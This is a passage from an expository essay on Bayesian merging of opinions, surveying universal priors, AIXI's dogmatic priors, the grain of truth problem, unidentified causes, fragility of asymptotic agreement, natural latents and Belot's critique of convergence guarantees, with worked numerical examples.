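Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, study when forecasts merge for priors that a computer could calculate. They call a second prior close to an agent's own if the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two give to the data has an average that stays bounded, when that average is calculated with the agent's prior. They prove that a data stream obeys all the statistical laws built into the agent's prior exactly when the agent's next-step forecasts merge,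 at a certain rate, with those of every close prior. They say the closeness condition is easy to check but substantive, because it requires the agents to share some basic assumptions about the process they are observing.

### A prior with room for every program

A more ambitious remedy is to give some weight to every model that a computer could run. There are only countably many programs, so there is enough probability to go round. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed such a *universal prior* in 1964. It is a mixture of all computable predictors, in which a predictor whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. If M is the universal prior and ν is any computable predictor, then for every finite record x of zeros and ones,

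M(x) ≥ 2^−K × ν(x).

Every computable prior is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to M. The inequality also limits how many mistakes an agent with prior M can make.

Suppose a K-bit program produces the data with no randomness, as a program can for the binary digits of π. That program gives the data probability 1, so M gives any initial stretch of them a probability of at least 2^−K. Whenever the agent thinks the wrong digit is more likely, it gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2, and the probability of the record so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most K times, however long the data run.

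For random data, the inequality means that the logarithm of ν(x)/M(x) is never more than K × ln 2. The average of this logarithm equals the sum, over all observations, of the expected Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true forecast and the agent's. Each divergence is at least twice the squared gap between the forecasts, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. So, over the whole infinite sequence,

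expected total of squared forecasting errors ≤ K × (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35K.

The length K depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. Suppose Alice and Bob use different machines, and a 1,000-bit program lets Bob's machine run anything written for Alice's. For every predictor, K is then at most 1,000 bits larger on Bob's machine than on Alice's. On data without randomness, his limit on mistakes is at most 1,000 higher than hers. On random data, his limit on total squared error is at most 347 higher. A difference of 347 is the total squared error of about 1,400 forecasts that are each off by 50 percentage points, or about 35,000 that are each off by 10.

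A modest amount of shared evidence can offset a very large initial disagreement. Alice's and Bob's prior odds could easily differ by a factor of 2^1,000, which is about 1 followed by 301 zeros. If the question was whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, about 8,500 tosses would make up for that factor.

The guarantee doesn't cover the early data, though. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for the data is longer than m bits, an agent might get all of the first m bits wrong. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that simplicity depends on the machine. After ten zeros, the simplest continuation may be more zeros on one machine and all ones on another. Two agents with universal priors can therefore make opposite forecasts from the same ten digits, and long-run convergence gives neither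 a reason to change its forecast.

### When the universal prior has to fit in a computer

Neth's main objection is that two defenses of universal priors don't work together. No program can calculate a universal prior, and defenders usually answer that computers can approximate it. When critics complain that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders answer that all universal priors eventually converge. Neth argues that the approximations need not converge.

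The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, it builds an infinite binary sequence by always choosing the next digit to which the prior assigns the lower probability, or zero if both are equally likely. The sequence is computable because the prior is. But the prior never gives the next digit more than a 50% chance, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. For the prior that treats every digit as a fair coin toss, the construction produces a very simple sequence consisting only of zeros.

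So every computable prior has a blind spot, and different priors may have different ones. If Alice's approximation gives positive probability to Bob's blind spot, absolute continuity fails, and by the Consensus-or-Polarization Law she must give some probability to the two of them polarizing. Designers could require all approximations to have the same blind spots, but that would mean making assumptions about the world, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. A defender might say that an agent can have the universal prior and use approximations only to report its opinions, but Neth doubts that any physical agent could have a prior it cannot compute.

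This refutes the claim that computable agents are guaranteed to agree without substantive assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are likely to disagree. Two approximations that mix the same list of predictors will merge, however differently they weight the predictors. Over a finite stretch of data, agents' forecasts can be close without absolute continuity. Suppose Bob gives every record of a million bits at least 2^−1,000 times the probability that Alice gives it. By the same reasoning as before, Alice expects the squared gaps between their forecasts to add up to at most 347 over the million bits, so she expects a typical gap of less than two percentage points.

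### Agents that act

When an agent acts instead of only watching, its beliefs affect what data it gets. It sees only the results of the actions it chooses, so a bad prior can keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter show how serious this problem is for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which has a universal prior over all computable environments and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

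Suppose an agent can press a left button, which gives a reward of 0.3 each time, or a right button, which gives 1. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that would put about 99% of its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but never gives any reward again once the agent presses right. The remaining 1% goes to an ordinary universal prior, so every computable environment still gets some weight. The agent values pressing right at less than 0.01, so it always presses left. Both parts of the prior predict the same results from pressing left, so the 99% never changes.

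In this example, a translation program of only 7 bits would let the dogmatic machine run anything written for the ordinary one. That 7-bit difference causes at most seven extra mistakes if the agent only predicts, but it can make an agent that acts press the wrong button forever. A dogmatic prior can even ruin prediction if the agent is rewarded for correct predictions and values rewards far into the future. Leike and Hutter describe a prior that makes AIXI get only a third of the digits right, fewer than it would by guessing.

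These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines that define them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. An agent can escape a bad prior by exploring more than it thinks worthwhile, but to be sure of escaping, it must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Two agents could therefore live in the same world and each correctly predict what its own button will do, yet disagree forever about each other's buttons. The merging theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't see the same data. They could tell each other their results, but this would help only if each thought the other's experience was a guide to its own.

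### Making room for the other agent

Agents who interact also have to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to do this if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. If each player also chooses the best response to its own beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so eventually no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

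Miller and Sanchirico object that there are uncountably many strategies, so players must already know a great deal about one another to put positive weight on the right one. The requirement is also circular, because Alice's strategy is her best response to a prior that includes Bob's strategy, and Bob's is his best response to a prior that includes hers. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

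*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the only strategies are to cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then to defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another of the same kind, so the players can have a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. This is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts.

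Programs that predict each other by simulation face a similar problem. If Alice's program simulates Bob's while his simulates hers, neither ever finishes. A program could also find out what others predict it will do and then do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) addresses this with an imaginary device. Programs can query it to check whether a program's probability of outputting a 1 is above a given threshold. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the device may answer at random. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above 50%, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the device answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs a 1 exactly half the time, so there is no contradiction.

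With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over that set. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can produce approximations that eventually reach any desired accuracy. Nobody can tell how accurate the approximations are at any given time.

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents must also learn how their environment works, because they may explore too little, as AIXI does. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the construction and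 showed that ordinary Bayesian agents converge as Kalai and Lehrer described when they know the rules of the repeated game they are playing.

Even here, the agents must share an oracle from the start, because all their programs must consult the same one. More than one oracle fits the definition. For example, if a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the oracle's answer, both 0 and 1 are correct answers. Two agents with different oracles could therefore make opposite predictions about that program, and each would be right according to its own oracle.

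## Does agreement on predictions bring agreement on causes?

Even when two priors satisfy absolute continuity, the merging theorem guarantees agreement only on questions that observations will settle. People more often argue about what caused the observations, such as whether a witness is lying or why a company's sales fell. Two agents can make the same forecasts forever and still disagree on such a question, because the hypotheses they favor may not be identified, meaning that each hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything the agents could observe.

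### An informant who may be honest or reversed

Alice and Bob want to know whether the world is in state A or state B, and both start out 50% confident in each. Their only evidence comes from an informant who says "a" or "b" every day. An honest informant names the true state 80% of the time, and a reversed one names the wrong state 80% of the time. Alice is 90% confident that the informant is honest, while Bob is 30% confident.

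Suppose the informant says "a" on 80% of days. Endless data then leave two explanations standing.

| Explanation | Alice's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|
| State A and an honest informant | 45% | 15% |
| State B and a reversed informant | 5% | 35% |

Both explanations fit every possible run of messages equally well, so no message changes the ratio of their probabilities. Alice and Bob agreed about the state before the first message. After the first "a", Alice gives state A a probability of 74% and Bob gives it 38%. Alice ends up at 45/50, or 90%, and Bob at 15/50, or 30%, a gap of 60 percentage points.

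Alice and Bob's forecasts were identical all along. Before the first message, each thought it 50% likely that the informant would mostly say "a" and 50% likely that it would mostly say "b", so the total variation distance between their views of all future messages was zero. Neither ruled out anything the other thought possible, so the merging theorem applies to and holds for them, but it covers only their beliefs about the messages.

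### When nobody knows exactly how reliable the evidence is

Alice and Bob consider only two kinds of informant. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) lets agents have any degree of doubt about what the signals mean. Two people watch the same endless sequence of signals, each "a" or "b" in the simplest version. Given the state, the signals are independent and "a" has a fixed probability, which neither person knows for certain. Each person has one prior over that probability for state A and another for state B, and neither prior rules out any value.

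The usual model assumes that everyone knows how likely each signal is in each state. Liang describes an odd consequence of this assumption. Someone who is sure that "a" comes up 75% of the time in state A and 25% of the time in state B, and who then sees only "a"s, will become more and more certain of state A but keep expecting a "b" a quarter of the time, however long the run gets. Real investigators would start to doubt the signal. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons program, but residue in every building suggests a faulty detector.

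Once people can doubt the signal, their beliefs settle at

long-run odds of A = prior odds of A × f_A(ρ) ÷ f_B(ρ).

Here ρ is the long-run share of "a", and f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ) are the probability densities that the person's prior gave to that share in states A and B. The formula holds because the person can learn ρ from a long sequence, and nothing else in the sequence helps them tell A from B. An infinite amount of data is therefore equivalent to a single observation of ρ, which has a finite likelihood ratio. That ratio was 0.9/0.1 for Alice and 0.3/0.7 for Bob.

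So two people with different priors will almost always end up with different odds. But is the difference small when their doubts are small?

### Why each expects to learn and the other not to

Agreement on predictions need not bring agreement on causes. Judy and Karl both think that the signal names the true state about three-quarters of the time. Judy is 99% sure that its accuracy is within half a percentage point of 76%, and Karl is 99% sure that it is within half a percentage point of 74%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%. Judy initially gives state A a probability of 1/3, and Karl gives it 2/3. The formula gives their final opinions.

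| Long-run share of "a" | Judy's probability for A | Karl's probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 74% | 33% | nearly 100% |
| 26% | 33% | nearly 0% |
| 24% | nearly 0% | 67% |
| Well away from all of these | 33% | 67% |

If the share is 76%, Judy sees what she expected in state A, and her odds on A rise by a factor of about 9,900. Karl did not expect 76% in either state, so only his 1% of leftover doubt can explain it. Under that doubt, an accuracy of 76% in state A was exactly as probable as an accuracy of 24% in state B, so his final belief equals his prior. Whatever the share is, their final beliefs differ by at least 33 percentage points.

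Judy is about 99% sure that the share will be near 76% or 24%, and at either value she learns the state and Karl doesn't. Karl is equally sure that the share will be near a value where he learns the state and Judy doesn't. They know each other's priors, and neither is being unreasonable about the other. Each just thinks that the other has the accuracy slightly wrong and will be confused by the result. Agreement requires each to be confident that both of them will learn the truth.

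This can delay trade. Suppose Judy owns an asset that pays $900 in state A and nothing in state B, and Karl can make her a take-it-or-leave-it offer now or after the signals arrive. She would sell now for $300, which gives Karl an expected profit of $300. If he waits, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that he will learn the state is A while Judy still values the asset at $300. His expected profit from waiting is $400, so he waits. If he expected the signals to convince them both, he would buy now, because he would make no profit by waiting.

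Acemoglu and colleagues prove that one can do the same to any model in which people know the accuracies. There is always a way to add doubts, as small as you like, that makes both people nearly certain of a large and permanent disagreement. Not all small doubts have this effect; they wouldn't if Judy and Karl had the same prior over the accuracy, for example.

Karl's reaction to 76% also looks backwards. He expected 74% in state A and 26% in state B, so 76% should surely have counted in favor of A. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider people for whom more "a"s never count against A. These people can still disagree permanently, but the result is weaker because each of them expects this in only one of the two states.

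### Heavy tails and thin tails

With more natural doubts, the outcome depends on how improbable people think large errors are. Suppose Judy and Karl both start at 50%. Judy expects an accuracy of 80%, Karl expects 60%, and both spread their doubts smoothly around those figures. In the long run, 80% of the signals are "a", so the accuracy is 80% if the state is A and 20% if it is B. Judy becomes nearly certain of A if her doubts are small. Karl was wrong by 20 points if the state is A and by 40 if it is B, so his final opinion depends on how much less probable he thought the larger error.

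| Typical size of Karl's doubts | His final probability for A, thin tails | His final probability for A, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99.8% | 77% |
| 5 points | nearly 100% | 79% |
| 1 point | nearly 100% | 80% |

The thin-tailed column uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. As it narrows, the probability of a 40-point error shrinks toward zero relative to that of a 20-point error, so Karl comes to agree with Judy. The heavy-tailed column uses the Cauchy distribution, whose density far from the center falls with the square of the distance, so an error twice as large is about a quarter as probable, however narrow the distribution. Karl's odds stop at about 4 to 1, and he and Judy stay 20 points apart.

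Acemoglu and colleagues show that this division is general. Agreement survives small doubts if their tails fall off exponentially, but fails if the tails fall off as a power of the distance. Heavy tails arise easily, because few people know exactly how badly they might have misjudged a source. If you believe that your errors follow a bell curve but don't know how wide it is, your overall distribution has heavy tails.

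The size of the lasting gap still depends on how different the expectations were. If Karl had expected 78% instead of 60%, the same heavy tails would leave him only about a tenth of a percentage point from Judy. So with smooth doubts, a large permanent disagreement about the state requires a substantial disagreement about the source. This makes the theorem less alarming than the first example with Judy and Karl suggests.

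### A long period of agreement

Even in that first example, Judy and Karl agree for a long time. Suppose the share of "a" is 76% throughout. After 100 signals, both give state A more than 99%, because a sample that small can't distinguish 76% from 74%, and either figure is strong evidence for A. Karl still gives A 99% after 5,000 signals. As it then becomes clearer to him that the share is not what he expected, his probability falls to 88% after 10,000 signals and 69% after 15,000, moving back toward 67%.

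Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a middle period exists if people would agree in the model without doubts, and that it can last as long as you like if the doubts are small enough. But it can also be short. In one case they calculate, the doubts are on the order of one part in a thousand, yet expected disagreement starts to grow quickly after only about 30 signals.

Nobody sees an infinite sequence of signals, so for many practical purposes only the middle period matters. But agreement during that period is not evidence that people will go on agreeing, even though someone who measured the gap between Judy and Karl after 1,000 signals would reasonably think their disagreement was settled.

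### Stories that pass through many hands

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) shows that the same kind of failure can occur among people who, unlike Judy and Karl, have a common prior. Its model resembles the children's game of telephone. Original sources each learn something about a yes-or-no question, such as whether avocados are good for your cholesterol, and pass it along a chain of people. Each retelling has a small chance of changing "yes" to "no" or the reverse. A learner hears the final versions from many separate chains and knows how long the chains are.

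Suppose each retelling has a 10% chance of changing a "yes" to a "no", and the same chance of changing a "no" to a "yes". Then the difference between the share of "yes" messages when the true answer is yes and the share when it is no falls by 20% with each retelling.

| Steps from the source | "Yes" messages if the answer is yes | "Yes" messages if the answer is no | Chains needed, very roughly |
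|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | a handful |
| 10 | 55.4% | 44.6% | 100 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 49.4% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 50.06% | 49.94% | 1 million |

The last column applies to a learner who knows the error rates exactly. This learner can always find the answer by hearing from enough sources, but the number of sources needed grows exponentially with distance.

Even slight uncertainty about the error rates can keep a learner from settling the question. If the answer is yes and both error rates are 10%, 50.6% of messages will be "yes" after 20 steps. The share will also be 50.6% if the answer is no and people turn "no" into "yes" in 10.45% of retellings, with the other error rate still at 10%. A learner who can't rule out the higher rate can't tell these cases apart, even with infinitely many chains. Jackson and colleagues prove that as the chains get longer, a learner with any continuous distribution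 over the ratio of the two error rates returns to their prior belief about the answer, however fast the number of sources grows.

A cardiologist who talks to the researchers and a reader at the end of 20 retellings can therefore start with the same prior, update perfectly and still disagree, because they are at different distances from the evidence. Neither has a mistaken model of the other, whereas Judy and Karl each think the other does. Long chains are common online. Jackson and colleagues mention a meme that people reposted more than 470,000 times, changing it in about 11% of cases.

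Aumann's theorem implies that the cardiologist and the reader would agree if they could make their opinions common knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that any noise in that conversation prevents common knowledge, but a single clear conversation would still help the reader a lot, because it replaces 20 retellings with one or two. Their result fits people who hear about a subject only through many retellings much better than it fits colleagues who talk directly.

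People also pass on ways of interpreting evidence, and this can lead them to agree again on a false conclusion. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) study agents who repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions and their neighbors' views of what each hypothesis predicts. In their running example, people judge a vaccine by who ends up in hospital. Some think an effective vaccine would keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital, so they count a merely good vaccine as a failure. If these people are influential enough, everyone adopts their standard and becomes confident that a working vaccine doesn't work. If people with accurate expectations are more influential, the same process corrects everyone else. The agents never check their interpretations against data, so the result covers only the effects of conversation. People who do check should fare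 better.

### When two agents must share a concept

So far, agreement on predictions has not brought agreement on causes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which it does. They ask when one agent can be sure that a latent variable in its own model is a function of the latent variables in another agent's model, so that the value of the first agent's variable can be calculated from the values of the second agent's.

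Their standard example is a container of gas with a steady temperature. Take two small regions of the gas that are some distance apart. The temperature has two properties:

- **Mediation.** Once you know the temperature, the details of one region tell you nothing more about the details of the other.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the temperature from either region alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable with both properties a *natural latent*. Suppose Alice's model of the gas uses temperature. Bob has never heard of temperature and models the gas with other variables, but he makes the same predictions about the two regions, and his variables also satisfy mediation. The theorem implies that Bob's variables must determine the temperature.

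Suppose the conditions hold exactly, and fix the values of Bob's variables. By mediation, the two regions are then independent, so a temperature reading from one is independent of a reading from the other. By redundancy, the two readings always match. Independent quantities can always match only if they never vary. (If two people toss separate coins and always get the same result, each coin must always land on the same side.) So once Bob's variables are fixed, the temperature is fixed too.

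Conversely, only natural latents carry the guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for everything the two regions share. For Alice's guarantee to cover every choice Bob might make, each region alone must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy are only approximately satisfied. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The winner of the first batch can nearly always be inferred from the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

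The theorem makes substantial assumptions about the agents. They must divide the world into the same two parts, both must have variables that explain everything the parts have in common, and they must make the same predictions about the two parts. A reply in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* concedes that this last condition must hold exactly, while the other two can hold approximately.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. Two engineers consider a communication channel that takes in a million bits and puts out a million bits. One is almost sure that the output copies the input, while the other is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in a quadrillion, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either engineer's mind. Their predictions are close by this measure, because 50 bits is very little next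 to a million. But the first engineer's natural latent is the entire message, and the second's is empty. The example is a problem for the mathematics, but less of one for agents who share data, because the engineers could settle their dispute by comparing one input with one output.

Exact natural latents are also rare. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses the example of two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners, where the variable they share is "what's in the room". One percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, so any application must use approximate ones. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, two quantities with a joint bell-curve distribution have no exact natural latent unless their relationship is degenerate.

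The theorem's implications for the honest-or-reversed informant are consistent with everything above. If we split the messages into a first thousand and a second thousand, whether the informant mostly says "a" or mostly says "b" is very nearly a natural latent, because either batch reveals it and the batches are independent once you know it. The theorem therefore implies that Alice and Bob must both have that concept, and they do agree about it. The state of the world fails the redundancy condition because neither batch reveals it, so the theorem does not apply to it.

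So Wentworth and Lorell's reply to the pessimists works for causes that can be fully inferred from each of at least two separate parts of the evidence. Many everyday concepts probably meet this condition, which may help explain why people can learn one another's words at all. Motives, hidden biases and the reliability of a source often don't meet it, and these are what Alice and Bob, and Judy and Karl, disagree about.

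### Evidence that tells the explanations apart

Alice and Bob need an observation that is more likely under one of their two surviving explanations than under the other. More messages from the same informant will never help, but Alice and Bob can get such an observation in several other ways.

Alice and Bob can test the informant on questions whose answers they already know. Suppose the informant gets eight out of ten right. Each right answer is four times as probable from an honest informant as from a reversed one, and each wrong answer is a quarter as probable, so the test has a likelihood ratio of 4⁶, or 4,096. Alice's confidence that the informant is honest rises from 90% to 99.997%, and Bob's rises from 30% to 99.94%. Their opinions about state A then converge too, which even an infinite number of messages could not achieve without the test. The test works only if the informant treats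 the test questions like any others, and a clever deceiver would answer them honestly. If Bob suspects this, they should hide the test questions among the real ones.

A second source can also settle the matter if both agents know how reliable it is. If the state is A, about 70 messages from a source known to be right 60% of the time would typically raise Bob's probability for A from 30% to 99%. Even a source known to be right 51% of the time would get him there eventually, so it is more useful here than a more accurate source that might be reversed.

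Adding a second informant whose honesty is also in doubt can widen the disagreement, even when the two informants agree. Suppose Alice thinks each informant is honest with probability 90%, independently of the other, and Bob thinks 30%. Both informants mostly say "a". Either the state is A and both are honest, or it is B and both are reversed. Alice's odds on A are now 0.81 to 0.01, or about 99%. Bob's are 0.09 to 0.49, or about 16%. The gap between them grows from 60 points with one informant to 83 with two.

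Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for messages passed from person to person. If a learner receives messages that have been relayed different numbers of times, and knows how many times each was relayed, the learner can infer something about the error rates from how the share of "yes" messages changes with each relay. Otherwise, the learner can seek messages from closer to the sources, or someone can measure how often people garble such messages and publish the results.

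Experiments work for the same reason. Suppose people who take a vitamin pill are healthier than people who don't. One doctor thinks the pill improves health, and another thinks healthy people are more likely to buy pills. Both explanations can fit any table of who takes the pill and who is healthy, so a larger survey of the same kind won't show which is right. If the doctors assign the pill by coin toss, the first expects the difference in health to remain and the second expects it to vanish. Observations will then settle the pill's effect, and the merging theorem applies to it.

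Acting on the world does not always resolve the disagreement, however. Acemoglu and colleagues note that agents who choose what to observe will still disagree unless their choices restore identification. For example, if a doctor recommends the pill to more patients but lets them decide whether to take it, the extra data will not settle the dispute.

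## What is a promise of eventual agreement worth?

By the merging theorem, if the two doctors assign the vitamin pill by coin toss and neither rules out what the other thinks possible, each can be certain that enough data will end their dispute. But each doctor's certainty comes from that doctor's own prior and includes no date by which they will agree. Critics have asked why it should impress anyone else.

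### Certainty by one's own prior

Carol is sure that a coin is fair, and Ivan is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each is certain that their own opinions will match the truth in the long run, but at most one of them is right. The philosopher Clark Glymour complained in 1980 that the convergence theorems show only what Bayesians expect of themselves. In 1992 John Earman called the results "narcissistic", because "almost surely" means with probability 1 under the same prior whose success is in question.

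Nielsen, who quotes both complaints, works out what it would take to drop those words. In an example adapted from his, someone gives a light bulb a 1/2 chance of failing on day 1, a 1/4 chance on day 2, a 1/8 chance on day 3 and so on, and wonders whether it will fail on an even-numbered day. As long as the bulb keeps working, their probability for an even-numbered day alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. If the bulb never fails, which they gave probability zero, the alternation continues forever.

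Nielsen proves that a Bayesian's opinions settle without exception only if the prior probability of the accumulated evidence stays above some fixed positive number. Endless tosses of a fair coin don't meet this condition. The condition is guaranteed to hold for everything an agent might learn only if there are finitely many possibilities.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) explains that simple problems allow a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's own prior. Suppose an agent gives positive probability to every range of biases a coin could have, however narrow. Then whatever the coin's bias is, the actual chance that the tosses will fail to lead the agent to it is zero.

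The guarantee can fail when an observation has infinitely many possible outcomes, such as a count of the clicks a Geiger counter makes in a minute. David Freedman showed in 1963 that for any two hypotheses about such a process, there is a prior with which an agent would take the first hypothesis seriously but become convinced of the second, even though the first is true. That agent starts out as certain of reaching the truth as the agent with the coin.

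### A volcano that keeps fooling its observer

Belot's own argument concerns questions that no finite record can settle. Suppose Lena records each year whether a volcano erupts, and wonders whether the eruptions will ever stop for good. She gives 50% probability to each of two hypotheses. In the first, the volcano has an independent 50% chance of erupting each year, forever. In the second, it behaves the same way until it falls permanently silent. The silence has a 1/2 chance of starting at once, a 1/4 chance of starting after one year, a 1/8 chance of starting after two, and so on.

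After n years, if the latest eruption came in year m, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the eruptions stop for good ≈ (2/3) × 2^(n − 2m).

So Lena favors "they stop" once the current quiet spell is longer than the whole record before it, and a single eruption changes her mind. Suppose the volcano erupts in years 1, 11, 31, 71, 151 and so on, with each gap twice as long as the last.

| Latest eruption | Her probability that they stop, just after it | Just before the next eruption |
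|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 33% | 99.4% |
| Year 11 | 0.05% | 99.4% |
| Year 31 | 1 in 2 billion | 99.4% |
| Year 71 | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ | 99.4% |

The eruptions never stop, but Lena keeps returning to 99.4% forever. At the start she was certain that this would not happen, because her prior gives the sequences that would cause it a total probability of zero.

She could assign a little probability to this particular sequence, but she would still fail on others. Belot proves that, for any question of this kind, every prior has infinitely many sequences on which it fails, and that any finite record could be the beginning of one.

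### Are the failures typical?

Belot also argues that the failures are typical in a topological sense, which doesn't rely on probabilities. This sense can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of any finite length to an endless sequence. The first player wants a sequence on which Lena gets at the truth, and the second wants one on which she doesn't. The second player can always win by adding a quiet spell longer than the record so far, followed by an eruption. When the second player has a sure way to win, topologists call the set the first player was aiming for *meager*, and they call whatever holds outside a meager set typical.

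Belot's argument then goes like this:

1. An agent is *open-minded* about a question if, after any finite record, some further data would make "yes" at least as likely as "no", and other further data would make it less likely.
2. Every open-minded agent fails on typical sequences, because the second player can always make the agent switch back and forth.
3. Every Bayesian agent gives its own failures probability zero.
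4. So an open-minded Bayesian must be certain of avoiding what typically happens.

He grants that no other method does better. Any rule for guessing the answer from finite records will also fail on typical sequences if it is open-minded. But someone who uses another rule can admit that their best method may fail, whereas a Bayesian can't. He also doesn't think we should ban open-mindedness. Someone watching a moon that may be tumbling chaotically has good reason to think that no finite record would settle whether its motion is periodic.

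Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that the topological standard defeats itself, because it requires extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. Suppose the first player in the game wants the share of heads in a series of coin tosses to settle down. On every turn, the second player can add heads until the share passes 99%, then tails until it falls below 1%. In a "typical" sequence, then, the share of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100% forever, which hardly anyone expects of a coin.

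This seems right, so "typical" in Belot's sense is a poor guide to what is likely. But his milder complaint still holds. Lena can see exactly how she might fail, yet she can't give failure even a one-in-a-billion chance.

### Making room for failure

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against agents with one precise prior, but not against agents whose opinions are ranges. Suppose Mona can't choose between Carol's view of the coin and Ivan's, so her opinion includes both. If Carol's view is right, Ivan's will never reach the truth, and vice versa. Mona therefore isn't certain that everything in her range will converge to the truth. But her range for "heads will make up half of the tosses in the long run" stays at 0 to 100% whatever she sees. In this example, her modesty comes from including priors that rule each other out,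 and the same conflict between priors stops Carol and Ivan from merging.

Another response is to give up *countable additivity*, the rule for adding up infinite lists of probabilities, which Savage's axioms don't include. The usual proofs of convergence rely on this rule. Elga (2015) argues in *Bayesian Humility* that Bayesians who reject it can count even extreme humility as rational.

Lena could become humble in this way by changing her second story so that a fair lottery over all the whole numbers picks the year the silence starts. Each year has probability zero, but some year is sure to come up. Lena then gives probability zero to the silence having started by any given date, so every finite record is equally probable under both stories. She will stay at 50% forever, and she knows it. But staying at 50% even after a thousand quiet years looks more like an inability to learn than like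 humility.

Worse, an agent's probabilities can approach certainty in something false. Such probabilities are called *deceptive credences*, and *Deceptive Credences* (2021) argues that the modest priors Elga and others have proposed lead to them. The lottery shows how this can happen. Suppose Lena knows that the volcano will fall silent, and thinks it equally likely that the date comes from the lottery or from the original chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an oracle tells her the date, she will become certain that it didn't come from the lottery, because the lottery gives every date probability zero and the original chances don't. She would conclude this even if the date did come from the lottery, and she can foresee that before the oracle tells her anything.

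Huttegger's *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) tries to allow modesty without abandoning the standard rules. It models an endless experiment as having more observations than any ordinary whole number, and it allows probabilities that are infinitely small but not zero. Agents in this model can expect to get close to the truth after some ordinary finite number of observations only if they would learn practically nothing more from later evidence. Otherwise they must give failure a positive probability that is not infinitely small.

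For example, suppose the question is whether the total number of heads will be even. If the coin is fair, the agent's probability stays at 50% until the last toss, so the agent expects to learn nothing useful at any ordinary stage. This question doesn't arise in the standard theory, because there is no last toss. Huttegger remarks that merging can be treated similarly, so two agents could be confident that they will agree about some questions and doubtful about others.

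This is the most attractive of the three replies, because it lets people be modest about hopeless questions without having to be modest about coins. But which questions are hopeless depends on the agent's prior, so two agents may disagree about that too.

### Sequences that look too regular

A short program could print the sequence of years that defeats Lena (1, 11, 31, 71 and so on). Since her prior gives the whole sequence probability zero, a program could also test for it. The sequence is therefore not random for Lena under the definition Zaffora Blando uses.

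Zaffora Blando proves that agents merge if they agree about which sequences are random. This gives "almost surely" some content, because the agents expect to agree on the basis of that shared view. She also observes that disagreement about which sequences are random leads to polarization. Her results don't answer Glymour, since what counts as random still depends on somebody's prior, but they let an outsider see what the agents are assuming.

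Vovk (2007) points out in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* that this approach is also limited because its definitions of randomness concern infinite sequences and never yield an explicit inequality for a finite one.

### What disagreement costs by a given date

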